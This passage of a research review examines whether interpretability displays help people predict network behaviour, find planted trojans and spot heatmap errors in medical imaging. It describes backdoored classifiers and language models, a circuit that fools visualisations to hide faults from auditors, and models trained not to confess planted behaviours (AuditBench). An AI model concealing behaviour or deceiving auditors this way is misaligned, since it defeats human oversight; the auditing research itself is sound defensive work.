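People shown exemplars were about 80 per cent accurate for all the networks. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Exemplars again helped more than feature visualisations, even for a network trained to resist deliberately misleading images. However, that network's feature visualisations helped people substantially more than those of the ordinary version. Researchers had developed the visualisation method mainly on GoogLeNet, so it may suit that network best. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each network but could not revisit every design choice.

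They also made the task harder for two of the networks by choosing less extreme query images while keeping the reference images the same. At the first level of difficulty, the query images came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very end. Such images still activate the unit strongly, but in a collection of a million photographs, 10,000 would activate it more. Accuracy fell almost to chance with feature visualisations and also fell sharply with exemplars.

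This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for a spurious cue, because a unit may affect the network's predictions through moderate responses to many ordinary images. People who have seen only what activates the unit most may not be able to predict those responses.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task was unfair. If strong and moderate activations formed separate peaks, the unit might respond to different things in each, and the reference images would not show what causes the moderate activations. They found a single smooth distribution, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because a unit could respond strongly to fur and moderately to grass without producing two peaks.

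### An improved visualisation method

The feature visualisations in these studies may simply have been poor. On recent networks, the standard method tends to produce images full of fine-grained noise. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, proposed a remedy called MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over real photographs and searches only for the phases:

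x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))

Here x is the image, r holds the magnitudes and φ holds the phases. F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves together. The program adjusts φ to raise the unit's activation. Since r stays fixed, the search cannot fill the image with more fine detail than photographs usually have. An optional mask fades out the areas that mattered least during the search.

Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people for a version of the occlusion task and analysed the answers of 174. Each person saw older feature visualisations, MACO images with or without the mask, or no reference images. The units came from the last layers of three networks, so each unit stood for a class, such as broccoli or peacock.

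In a pilot study, people without reference images were right 83 per cent of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. So for the main study, the researchers moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same object.

They measured the benefit of each display in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The last column of the table illustrates the size of these benefits by assuming that people without reference images were right 60 per cent of the time.

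| | Gain in log-odds over no images | Accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Older feature visualisations | 0.26 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 79% |

Both versions of MACO helped significantly more than no images and more than the older visualisations. Fel and colleagues conclude that the older method does not help people understand deeper networks, but a small benefit, like the one in the 2021 study, is still quite possible. The older method's estimated gain, calculated from their other comparisons, is 0.26. This is about twice its likely standard error, but it is not significant after correction for multiple testing.

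The study is good evidence that a better method of synthesis can help people more. However, it had no group with exemplars, so it does not show that MACO is better than this simple alternative. The units were also unusually easy to describe, so someone who read the word "broccoli" might have done as well as someone who saw a synthesised picture of it.

The researchers excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance. If all 191 had been guessing, only nine or ten would be expected to score that low, so some participants probably misunderstood the question and consistently chose the wrong copy. But the same rule would also exclude people who chose wrongly because the picture misled them.

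### When a visualisation has nothing to do with photographs

A feature visualisation can look meaningful without reflecting how the unit treats natural images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a small circuit to Inception V1. The circuit contains a classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images with 99.49 per cent accuracy. For a photograph, the circuit passes on the response of a unit that detects, say, feathers. For a synthesised image, it passes on the response of a unit that detects doughnuts.

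A circuit built into a network can make a visualisation program produce a doughnut for a unit that responds to feathers in photographs. When researchers altered the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A developer could use such a circuit to hide a fault from an outside auditor.

Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered Inception V1. For each class, they compared the activations from a feature visualisation with those from photographs. In the first two thirds of the network, a synthesised cat produced activations no more similar to those for cat photographs than photographs of other classes did. The similarity increased in the last third.

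The researchers conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that early layers may process synthesised and natural images differently, since a synthesised cat need not have the colours and textures of a real one. But they expected more similarity in the layers that respond to parts of objects. The result is a good reason for caution, but the conclusion seems too strong. Borowski and colleagues' participants used feature visualisations to predict how units in many layers respond to photographs, and did much better than chance.

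Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what a visualisation can guarantee. Suppose f(x) is a unit's response to an image x. A perfect feature visualisation gives the images with the highest and lowest responses, f_max and f_min. Someone who always guesses the midpoint between them will never be wrong by more than:

(f_max − f_min) / 2

For neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there could be another whose highest and lowest responses come from the same images but whose responses to other images are very different. No method can even guarantee to tell correctly whether the response to a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. A guarantee requires strong additional knowledge, such as a low limit on how quickly the response can change between images.

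This is compatible with people being right 82 per cent of the time. The theorem covers every function that a network could compute, including some that ordinary training may never produce. The experiments measured average performance on units from trained networks, using photographs that activated the units very strongly or very weakly. Someone who knows only which images activate a unit most and least can't be sure how it will respond to any other image, but will usually be right that an image similar to the first activates it more than an image similar to the second.

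Above-chance scores therefore do not guarantee that a given visualisation is reliable, especially if someone may have tampered with the network. Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisations useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. They recommend combining visualisations with other methods, including exemplars, although they note that exemplars can be manipulated too.

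### Ratings of learned concepts

A single unit may not be the best thing to explain, because a network can spread one feature over many units. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) use a sparse autoencoder to extract such features, which they call concepts. They build the concepts into a network whose design lets them divide each concept's activation exactly among the image's pixels. For each concept, they show exemplars, the ten photographs that activate it most, with or without saliency maps of these pixel contributions. They use no synthesised images.

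In the study, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable and consistent the concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5. The study covered 200 concepts and, for comparison, 60 ordinary channels from a similar network. No volunteer saw the same concept both with and without maps. Volunteers rated the concepts much higher than the channels, and the maps raised the ratings further, by about half a point for concepts from an early layer.

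The benefit of the maps is uncertain because the published comparison covers only concepts whose average rating without them was 2.5 or less. The 38 participants were divided into ten groups, so only about four people rated each version of a concept. Some concepts will have averaged low by chance, and a second group would probably have rated these higher even without maps.

The study collected ratings and did not ask participants to predict anything about a new photograph, so a high rating may mean only that the ten photographs look alike. Consistent with this, every participant's ratings of concepts from a late layer correlated positively with an automatic score of how similar the highlighted regions were. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could test prediction with the two-photograph task, because the network computes a concept's response to any photograph. One group would see the exemplars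 alone and another would see them with maps.

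## Whether synthesised images help people identify a planted trigger

People can predict which photograph activates a unit without being able to name what the unit responds to. Casper and colleagues tested naming more directly by showing synthesised images to 1,000 people and asking them to pick out the planted trigger. They also scored saliency maps against the position of planted triggers.

A synthesis program starts from an output, such as "cicada", and searches for an image that makes the network produce that output. Unlike a saliency map, it does not need an image that contains the trigger, so an engineer who has only clean photographs could still use it.

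### Twelve triggers and nine methods

Casper and colleagues planted twelve trojans in one ImageNet classifier, four of each kind:

- *Patch trojans* respond to a small picture pasted into a photograph. A smiley, for instance, makes the network report a bullfrog.
- *Style trojans* respond when a program repaints a whole photograph in the style of another image, such as jellybeans or wood grain.
- *Natural-feature trojans* respond to an object that is already in the photograph, such as a fork. To plant these, the researchers only changed the labels of training photographs that contained the object.

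The patch and style triggers produced the planted output 82 to 100 per cent of the time, and the natural features did so 31 to 43 per cent of the time.

Four of the nine methods are feature visualisations. They produce images that activate either the output unit for the planted class or the ten units in the previous layer that raise this output most. For each target, one method builds the image by adding up waves (Fourier), and another uses a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position (CPPN).

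The other five methods look for a patch that produces the planted output when pasted into other photographs. Two of them, adversarial patches and the trigger-recovery method TABOR, adjust pixels directly. Two more adjust an image generator so that the patches look more like real objects. One changes the generator's internal activations and the other retrains it. The fifth, SNAFUE, makes synthetic patches and then searches a large collection of real images for the ones that the network represents most similarly to the patches.

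For every trojan, each method produced 100 images, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective.

### The fork question

The researchers ran ten surveys of 100 people each, one for each of the nine methods and one that combined the images from all of them. Nobody could take more than one survey, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

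One of the twelve questions concerned the fork. The network labels about 31 per cent of photographs containing a fork as cicadas. Participants saw ten images that a method had produced for the output "cicada" and chose which of eight objects the images resembled. The options were a fork and seven objects that the researchers chose because they were similar to a fork in colour or meaning. Participants did not need to know anything about cicadas or neural networks.

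When shown patches from the generator with adjusted activations, 98 per cent of people chose the fork. The share who chose correctly was 90 per cent with adversarial patches, 83 per cent with CPPN images of the output unit, 71 per cent with SNAFUE and 39 per cent with CPPN images of inner units. With each of the other four methods, it was 10 per cent or less, below the 12.5 per cent expected from random guessing.

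With patches from the retrained generator, only 1 per cent of people chose the fork. These images probably looked more like one of the wrong options, since people who were guessing would have chosen the fork more often. Almost everyone identified the trigger with the other generator method, which differs only in which part of the generator the program adjusts.

### Results for the three kinds of trigger

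The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four trojans of each kind and over all twelve.

| | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner units, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Output unit, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner units, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Output unit, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
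| Generator, adjusted activations | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Generator, retrained | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

No single method averaged more than 50 per cent, and none worked for style trojans. TABOR had the highest average on style trojans, at 27 per cent, and its images look essentially like random noise.

The standard error of each method's score on one trojan is at most 5 points, so two such scores must differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The averages over twelve trojans have a standard error of about 1 point if each person's answers are independent. The better generator method therefore clearly beat the CPPN images of the output unit on these twelve trojans, by 47 per cent to 37. All nine methods together scored 49 per cent, but their 2-point lead over the best single method could easily be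 due to chance.

These standard errors reflect variation between people but not the much larger variation between triggers. Compared with the CPPN images of the output unit, the better generator method did 35 points worse on the smiley and 74 points better on the sandwich. If the twelve trojans are treated as a sample of possible triggers, its overall 10-point lead has a standard error of about 10 points, so the results are a poor guide to which method would work better on a new trigger.

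### Output units and inner units

Casper and colleagues concluded that visualising inner units was less effective than visualising the output unit. With CPPN images, people were right 37 per cent of the time for the output unit and 24 per cent for inner units. Much of this gap comes from the smiley trigger, which people identified 97 per cent of the time for the output unit and 31 per cent for inner units. With Fourier images, people scored at chance for both, so the conclusion rests on the CPPN images alone.

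The researchers suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through several units acting together, and that images of single units also show much that is unrelated to the trigger. This would be a problem for engineers who examine a network one unit at a time. An image may help people predict what one unit responds to, as in the experiments with pairs of photographs, but not help them find the fault that the unit contributes to.

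### Seeing all the images at once

For each of the eight patch and natural-feature trojans, at least 69 per cent of people identified the trigger using the most successful method. Choosing the best method for each trojan in hindsight would average 89 per cent, while people who saw the images from all nine methods averaged 70 per cent. For the doughnut, 86 per cent were right when they saw only the retrained generator's images, but 45 per cent were right when they saw the images from all nine methods. For the strawberry, the figures were 69 and 35 per cent.

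Casper and colleagues recommend combining methods, because nobody can predict which one will succeed on a given trojan. This is sensible, but the combined survey suggests that a clear image is less useful when it appears among misleading ones. An engineer with nine sets of images also needs a way to decide which to believe. They could paste the suspected object into new photographs and see whether the network's output changes.

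### A model as the judge

Surveys are expensive, so the researchers also ran the same questions through CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well images and texts match. Its average confidence in the correct option was between 6 and 21 per cent, depending on the method.

CLIP also ranked the methods in nearly the opposite order to people. Its confidence in the right answer was highest with the Fourier images of the output unit, which left people at chance, and lowest with the generator method that helped people most. Across the nine methods, the correlation between CLIP's average and people's is about −0.85. A bias towards certain options may be part of the reason. The clownfish and sandwich questions account for two thirds of CLIP's total score with the Fourier images of the output unit.

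Casper and colleagues concluded that human trials remain the best standard. A newer model might do better, but these results are a reason to check any automatic judge against people before using it.

### Recognising a trigger and discovering one

Picking out a fork from eight options is easier than naming it unprompted. People also had no "none of these" option, so they had to choose something even when they recognised nothing in the images. If everyone who did not recognise the trigger guessed evenly among the eight options, the combined survey's 49 per cent score would mean that about 42 per cent recognised it.

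People's guesses also favoured some options over others. Casper and colleagues point out that a meaningless image may happen to resemble the right option more than the others. They suspect this happened with TABOR and some of the style trojans. For the jellybean trojan, 45 per cent of people chose correctly from the noise TABOR produced.

The study had no control group that saw uninformative images, so it did not measure how often people pick the right trojan by guessing. Images made for a different trojan would be a good placebo. The closest substitute is the results for the three methods that largely failed, TABOR and the two Fourier versions. People who saw those images were right 14 per cent of the time on average, which is near chance, but the figure ranged from 2 per cent for the wood grain trojan to 31 per cent for the jaguar style trojan. Uneven guessing cannot explain scores above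 90 per cent, but a score of 30 or 40 per cent on one trojan may reflect the answer options more than the images.

Every question also concerned an output that really had a planted trigger, so the surveys measured hits but not false alarms. They cannot show whether people could tell a trojaned class from an ordinary one. An engineer would have to look through the images for all 1,000 classes, most of which would have no trojan. Some of those ordinary classes would still have images showing a recognisable object that makes the network misclassify. In a separate experiment on a smaller ImageNet classifier, Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. For all but one pair, it found a real image that made the network mistake at least one photograph of the first class for the second, even though nobody had planted these weaknesses. For example, pasting a cat onto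 an envelope could make the network classify the envelope as a carton.

The surveys also did not compare synthesised images with saliency maps, since participants never saw the maps. Casper and colleagues nevertheless argue that synthesis does "more with less", because it needs no images with the trigger.

### Whether planted triggers are too easy

Networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that trojans may be much easier to find than natural faults. They add that failure on their benchmark may not be strong evidence against a method. The small number of trojans and the single question format justify this caution, but the ease of the task does not. If trojans are easier to find than natural faults, an engineer has less reason to trust a method that misses them on harder cases, and success on the benchmark is weaker evidence that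 a method would find natural faults.

Triggers that reliably produced their planted output were not always easy to identify. The elephant-skin style produced its output every time, but no more than 43 per cent of people identified it with any method. Everyone identified the sandwich with the retrained generator, although it produced its output only 37 per cent of the time. Some of the difference in identification rates between kinds of trojan may come from the answer options, which were words for natural features and pictures for patches and styles.

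In *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper defends trojan discovery as a practical test, partly because it can be used on both methods that need data containing the trigger and methods that do not. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) later gave a more modest reply in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, acknowledging that not all real faults resemble trojans and calling the benchmark "a basic sanity check".

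### The 2024 competition

The competition invited researchers to beat the 49 per cent record on the same twelve trojans. Entrants submitted ten images or captions per trojan, and the organisers again surveyed 100 people for each entry. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers' results page, ranks the four entries as follows:

1. Yun and colleagues set a new record with a modified version of the retrained generator.
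2. Moore and colleagues synthesised a rough patch, had a program describe it in words, and then had an image generator redraw it to fit the description.
3. Nicolson used no images. His method, TextCAVs, adapts the concept scores of TCAV and lists the words to which an output is most sensitive.
4. Tagade and Rumbelow optimised pixels to activate the output unit, with few restrictions on how the image could look.

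The fourth entry is the closest to ordinary feature visualisation. Tagade and Rumbelow found that the normal features of a class tended to obscure the trigger. This is a general difficulty with visualising an output unit, because the image produced for the class "bullfrog" may show an ordinary bullfrog without the trigger.

The new record warrants some caution because the twelve triggers were public. Entrants could compare their images with the right answers and adjust their methods.

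Style triggers remained hard to find. The program-generated descriptions that Moore and Shriver published were wrong for all four styles. The description for wood grain, for instance, was "many birds that are sitting on a tree branch". Casper and colleagues suggest that current methods may fail to show styles or that crowdworkers may be unable to recognise them. The first explanation seems more likely, because the answer options were pictures of the styles, so an image showing the right texture should have been fairly easy to match. Showing people the true texture as an oracle display would settle the question.

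### Guessing four secret triggers

A second challenge came closer to testing discovery. The network had four more natural-feature trojans, whose triggers the organisers kept secret. Entrants could use any method to find the triggers and had one guess at each, with no list of options.

| | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
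| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Hieu Minh Nguyen (SNAFUE) | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Fifteen of the twenty guesses were right. This is the benchmark's best evidence that such methods can help people find a trigger, since nobody could have named a spoon or a chair so often by luck. Two of the wrong guesses seem to describe the planted output instead of the trigger. The carrot made the network output "drum", and the guess was a barrel, which looks similar. The potted plant made it output "punching bag", and the guess was boxing gloves.

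The entrants were specialists using their own methods, and they knew that an ordinary object triggered each of the four outputs. The two entries that found all four triggers also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Yun and colleagues looked for classes that only the trojaned network confused, and Nicolson looked for words that only the trojaned network was sensitive to. Engineers who receive a suspicious network often have no clean version to compare it with.

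Synthesised images were also not essential. Nicolson found every secret trigger himself using a method that produces only words, and *TextCAVs* (2024) presents this success as a sign of the method's potential for interactive debugging. He came only third with crowdworkers, however, so a display that suits its developer may be less useful to people who see only the result.

### Planted behaviour in language models

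Researchers have also planted triggers and hidden behaviours in language models, where the counterpart of a feature visualisation is often a list of the words that activate a feature. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a test of whether such features reveal a trojan. The poisoned model answered questions about a passage normally unless the passage contained the word "playfully", which it then gave as its answer. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of this model and of a clean one. Many of the resulting features looked meaningful, such as those that activated on words for quantities or for music.

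They then recorded which features were active on neutral words, such as a year, in passages with and without the trigger. If the autoencoders had learned a trojan feature, the trigger should have changed the active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but so did "talkative", a harmless word included as a control, so the researchers could not conclude that any feature represented the trojan. Without the control word, the same data would have looked like evidence of a trojan feature. The test covered one poisoned model, and the researchers note that autoencoders might still learn such a feature with different training.

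*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools on a larger scale, using 56 language models with planted behaviours that they were further trained not to confess to. The investigator is an AI agent. Its developers can vary its tools and measure how often it finds the behaviour, which separates a tool's contribution from the agent's other abilities. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that use only the model's inputs and outputs. The most effective of these used other models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation.

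Some tools that did well on their own did not improve the agent's results. How the developers planted a behaviour also mattered a good deal. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, so a tool's score depends partly on which method the experimenter chose.

An AI agent may interpret a list of features better or worse than a person, and it can try far more prompts. To measure how much a feature display helps human auditors, researchers would need to compare people with and without the display, giving both groups the same access to the model and its training data.

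## Whether a heatmap helps people find an anomaly in the image itself

In most of the studies so far, people used a display to learn something about a model. But a radiologist reading a scan wants to find an anomaly in the image, and the network is only an aid. Developers often show the network's prediction with a heatmap, hoping doctors will look where the map is bright and notice if the network has relied on the wrong area.

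A heatmap can help by showing people where to look. *Exploring Saliency Bias in Manipulation Detection* (Krinsky, Bettis and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which viewers switched between two versions of a picture and noticed a changed object only when they focused on it. Similarly, a bright patch on a heatmap may lead a radiologist to examine a faint nodule they would otherwise have passed over.

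But a heatmap may also draw attention away from a nodule that it leaves dark, or make a wrong prediction look well founded by highlighting a harmless shadow. If a heatmap marks a proportion p of the anomalies, the change in the proportion that people find is:

change = p × g − (1 − p) × l

Here g is the increase in the chance of finding an anomaly that the map marks, and l is the decrease for an anomaly that it leaves unmarked. If the map marks half of the anomalies, raises the chance of finding those by 20 percentage points and lowers the chance of finding the others by 10, the overall chance of finding an anomaly rises by 5 points. The formula leaves out false alarms.

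### What 68 studies found

*How explainable AI affects human performance* reviews 68 studies from 52 publications, found in a search in early 2024. Of these, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. The maps helped in 26 studies, did harm in 14 and made no difference in 33. The counts total more than 47 because one study can report a benefit in one condition and harm in another.

The counts show that results vary, but they are a poor measure of how much maps help. A study in which maps helped overall but did harm in one condition counts equally towards both totals. Only 53 per cent of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis, so some benefits may be due to chance, and some null results may come from studies too small to detect an effect.

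Maps helped more often when people judged the model than when they judged the image, and they helped most consistently when people looked for a model's bias. Maps did not help people recognise everyday objects or tell similar birds or dogs apart. They usually didn't help doctors with medical images, and they didn't help experts find mines in sonar images. A few image classification studies reported benefits, but they used weak comparisons, such as random guessing.

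The effect of the maps also depended on whether the AI's prediction was correct. Maps helped people judge the model mostly when its prediction was wrong, but helped them judge the image only when the prediction was correct. This makes sense, because an engineer needs to see where a model went wrong, while a radiologist needs to be shown the right place. But it limits the maps' value to radiologists, who could often have reached the right answer in those cases by following the prediction.

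Maps consistently helped with teaching. People who saw them as feedback while learning to distinguish similar categories did better in a later test. In a study of experienced chess players choosing moves, one kind of map helped the players and two others made them worse. Citing this study, the review also warns that people may miss important features that a map fails to highlight.

Only six of the 68 studies used medical images. The review therefore says more about crowdworkers looking at everyday photographs than about doctors.

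### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

The closest clinical match to a planted-flaw experiment is a randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results, and a chest X-ray.

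The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that each clinician first judged two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from reasonably accurate models and three from deliberately biased ones. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with all six predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained a network to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps accurately showed the flaw by highlighting bones and other areas outside the lungs.

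The clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time without AI. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 | 1.5 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 | 2.3 |

(The last difference is 2.3 because the researchers calculated it before rounding.)

The second difference is nearly the same as the first. It should have been much larger if the heatmaps had let clinicians recognise the biased models, so there is no sign that clinicians used the maps to tell good predictions from bad ones.

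The trial is less conclusive about whether heatmaps reduced the harm. The 2.3-point difference has a confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have prevented nearly two thirds of the 11.3-point loss or made it slightly worse. But the interval excludes a full recovery, which is a strong result because Jabbour and colleagues had made the highlights obviously irrelevant and expected clinicians to notice.

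We can't tell from the diagnoses alone whether clinicians overlooked the strange highlights or saw them and followed the prediction anyway. Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who sees highlighted bones has to work out that bone density indicates age and that the model may be using age as a shortcut. However, it should have been enough to notice that the map for a lung disease didn't highlight the lungs.

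Most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have, and the heatmaps did little to prevent this. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies of mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays in which incorrect AI output also led radiologists to make incorrect decisions. Radiologists might still have understood these heatmaps better than the trial's participants did, and any clinician might have been more careful with a real patient than in a web survey.

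### What the heatmap adds to the prediction

A heatmap normally comes with a prediction, and the prediction alone may change a doctor's mind. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, separated the two effects. Ten ophthalmologists used a five-level scale to grade 1,796 retinal photographs from patients with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They worked without assistance, with a bar chart of a model's scores for each grade, or with the chart and an integrated gradients heatmap.

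The table shows how well they detected disease that was at least moderate. The last two rows are calculated from the published averages.

| | Unassisted | Grades only | Grades and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| False alarms | 3.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.65 | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The bar chart alone accounts for 8.1 points of the 9.3-point rise in hits between the first and last columns. Adding the heatmap left d′ unchanged and, if anything, made the ophthalmologists slightly more willing to report disease. The other results fit this reading, since the ophthalmologists with the chart and heatmap graded patients with the disease more accurately but graded patients without it less accurately (p = 0.006).

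Both kinds of assistance slowed grading. Grading times fell as the experiment went on, most sharply with heatmaps, so the ophthalmologists may have been learning to use the maps or to ignore them.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) gives two examples in which doctors who saw a model's scores without a heatmap graded more accurately than unassisted doctors. In the first, two of three unassisted doctors missed a sight-threatening case, but all three who saw the scores caught it. In the second, the model gave its highest score to "no disease" and a lower one to "moderate", which was the correct grade. Two of three unassisted doctors chose "no disease", but all three who saw the scores chose "moderate", because the bar chart of scores showed them that the model was unsure. These are selected cases, but they suggest that doctors can benefit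 from seeing a model's uncertainty without being shown where to look.

A study of brain scans had a similar result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans without AI, then with a prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when the map was added. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. It amounts to about seven more correct readings out of the 875 in each condition, and since the map always came last, some of those seven may be due to seeing the scan again.

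The order of the readings is a larger problem in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images without a heatmap and then again with a Grad-CAM map. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and they took about 25 per cent less time. Seeing the images a second time could have made them both faster and more accurate, even without the map. They also never assessed the images with the network's prediction alone, so the study cannot separate the benefit of the heatmap from that of learning the network's answer.

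*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) used a better set of comparisons. Three radiologists looked for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) in 160 X-rays, 110 of which showed it. They judged each X-ray first with the model's prediction and then with a map as well. Of the maps, 140 were real, ten were random, and ten were based on outlines of the pneumothorax, as an oracle display. The random and oracle displays each received only 30 judgements, ten from each radiologist. Even if those judgements were independent, the standard error of a percentage could be as high as 9 points, so only a very large effect would be detectable.

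Many medical studies do not test readers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* reviewed 14 studies of breast imaging and found none that measured the effect of explanations on readers or their work. Five of the 14 judged the explanations only by whether they looked plausible.

### How often the heatmap marks the right place

A heatmap can direct a radiologist's search only if it marks the anomaly. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared maps with radiologists' own markings. According to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, the seven methods tested located disease less accurately than radiologists did. For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes, and accuracy improved when the model's confidence was higher.

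Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health. They tested both networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the experts' outline for 57.5 per cent of 520 findings at Stanford with the convolutional network, and for 38.1 per cent with the transformer. Radiologists who marked one point per finding were right 88.8 per cent of the time. In the X-rays from Hanoi, the convolutional network's map was right for only 32.7 per cent of findings.

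If viewers look mainly at the brightest spot, these figures can be used as p in the formula. With p at 57.5 per cent, a map improves detection unless the loss for unmarked findings is more than 1.35 times the gain for marked ones. With p at 32.7 per cent, a loss about half the size of the gain cancels the benefit. Nobody has measured the gain and loss for these maps, so we can't tell from the hit rates whether radiologists would do better or worse with them. Because the hit rates differ, the answer could change from one hospital to another.

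The averages also combine very different findings. The convolutional network's map marked an enlarged heart in 96.4 per cent of cases at the National Institutes of Health, but marked thickening of the lung's lining in only 5.3 per cent of cases in Hanoi. The heart is large and near the middle of the image, so a bright spot can easily land on it, and a radiologist needs little help to find it.

A bright spot in the wrong place may still show accurately what the network used, but it misdirects the radiologist all the same.

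### Whether a misplaced highlight warns of a wrong prediction

A radiologist might still use the map as a check and distrust any prediction whose highlights fall in an odd place. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether this could work, using a program in place of readers. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of the map's importance inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

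E is 1.5 if 60 per cent of the importance falls in a region that covers 40 per cent of the image, and 1 if the importance is spread evenly. They then tested whether E was higher for correct positive predictions than for wrong ones, and compared it with the model's margin, the distance between its score and the cut-off for reporting a disease. The table shows the AUCs for the convolutional network; an AUC of 0.5 is chance.

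| | Concentration on the chest (E) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heatmap measure was uninformative at the first two sites and less informative than the margin at the third. In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of the network's positive predictions were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this share to 42.1 per cent, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3 per cent.

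Adding E to a detector based on the model's confidence never raised its AUC by more than 0.011, and it made the detector worse for the convolutional network in Hanoi. At the original hospital, predictions with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often once the researchers took confidence into account, but in Hanoi they were right more often. A doctor who learned which maps to trust at one hospital could therefore be misled at another.

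Part of the reason is that the map and the prediction come from the same calculation. The convolutional network averages each of its final feature maps A_k over the N positions in the grid, multiplies each average by a weight w_k and adds a constant b. Its score for a disease can therefore be written as:

S = b + (1/N) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j)

M is the class activation map, which Grad-CAM reproduces for this kind of network apart from scaling and the removal of negative values. The score is the map's average plus a constant, so a bright map does not independently confirm a high score. The map's layout could still reveal something that the score does not, but it added almost nothing useful in this experiment.

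E is a crude measure. Fewer than 3 per cent of the convolutional network's positive predictions had an E below 1, so nearly all of its maps highlighted the chest more than the rest of the image. A radiologist could notice subtler errors, such as a highlight on the healthy lung of a patient whose other lung is diseased. Chapagai and colleagues' results are strong evidence against an automatic alarm based on E, but weaker evidence about what an expert could see. Jabbour and colleagues' trial gives more direct evidence on that, although its participants were not radiologists.

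### Fraudulent payments and matching documents

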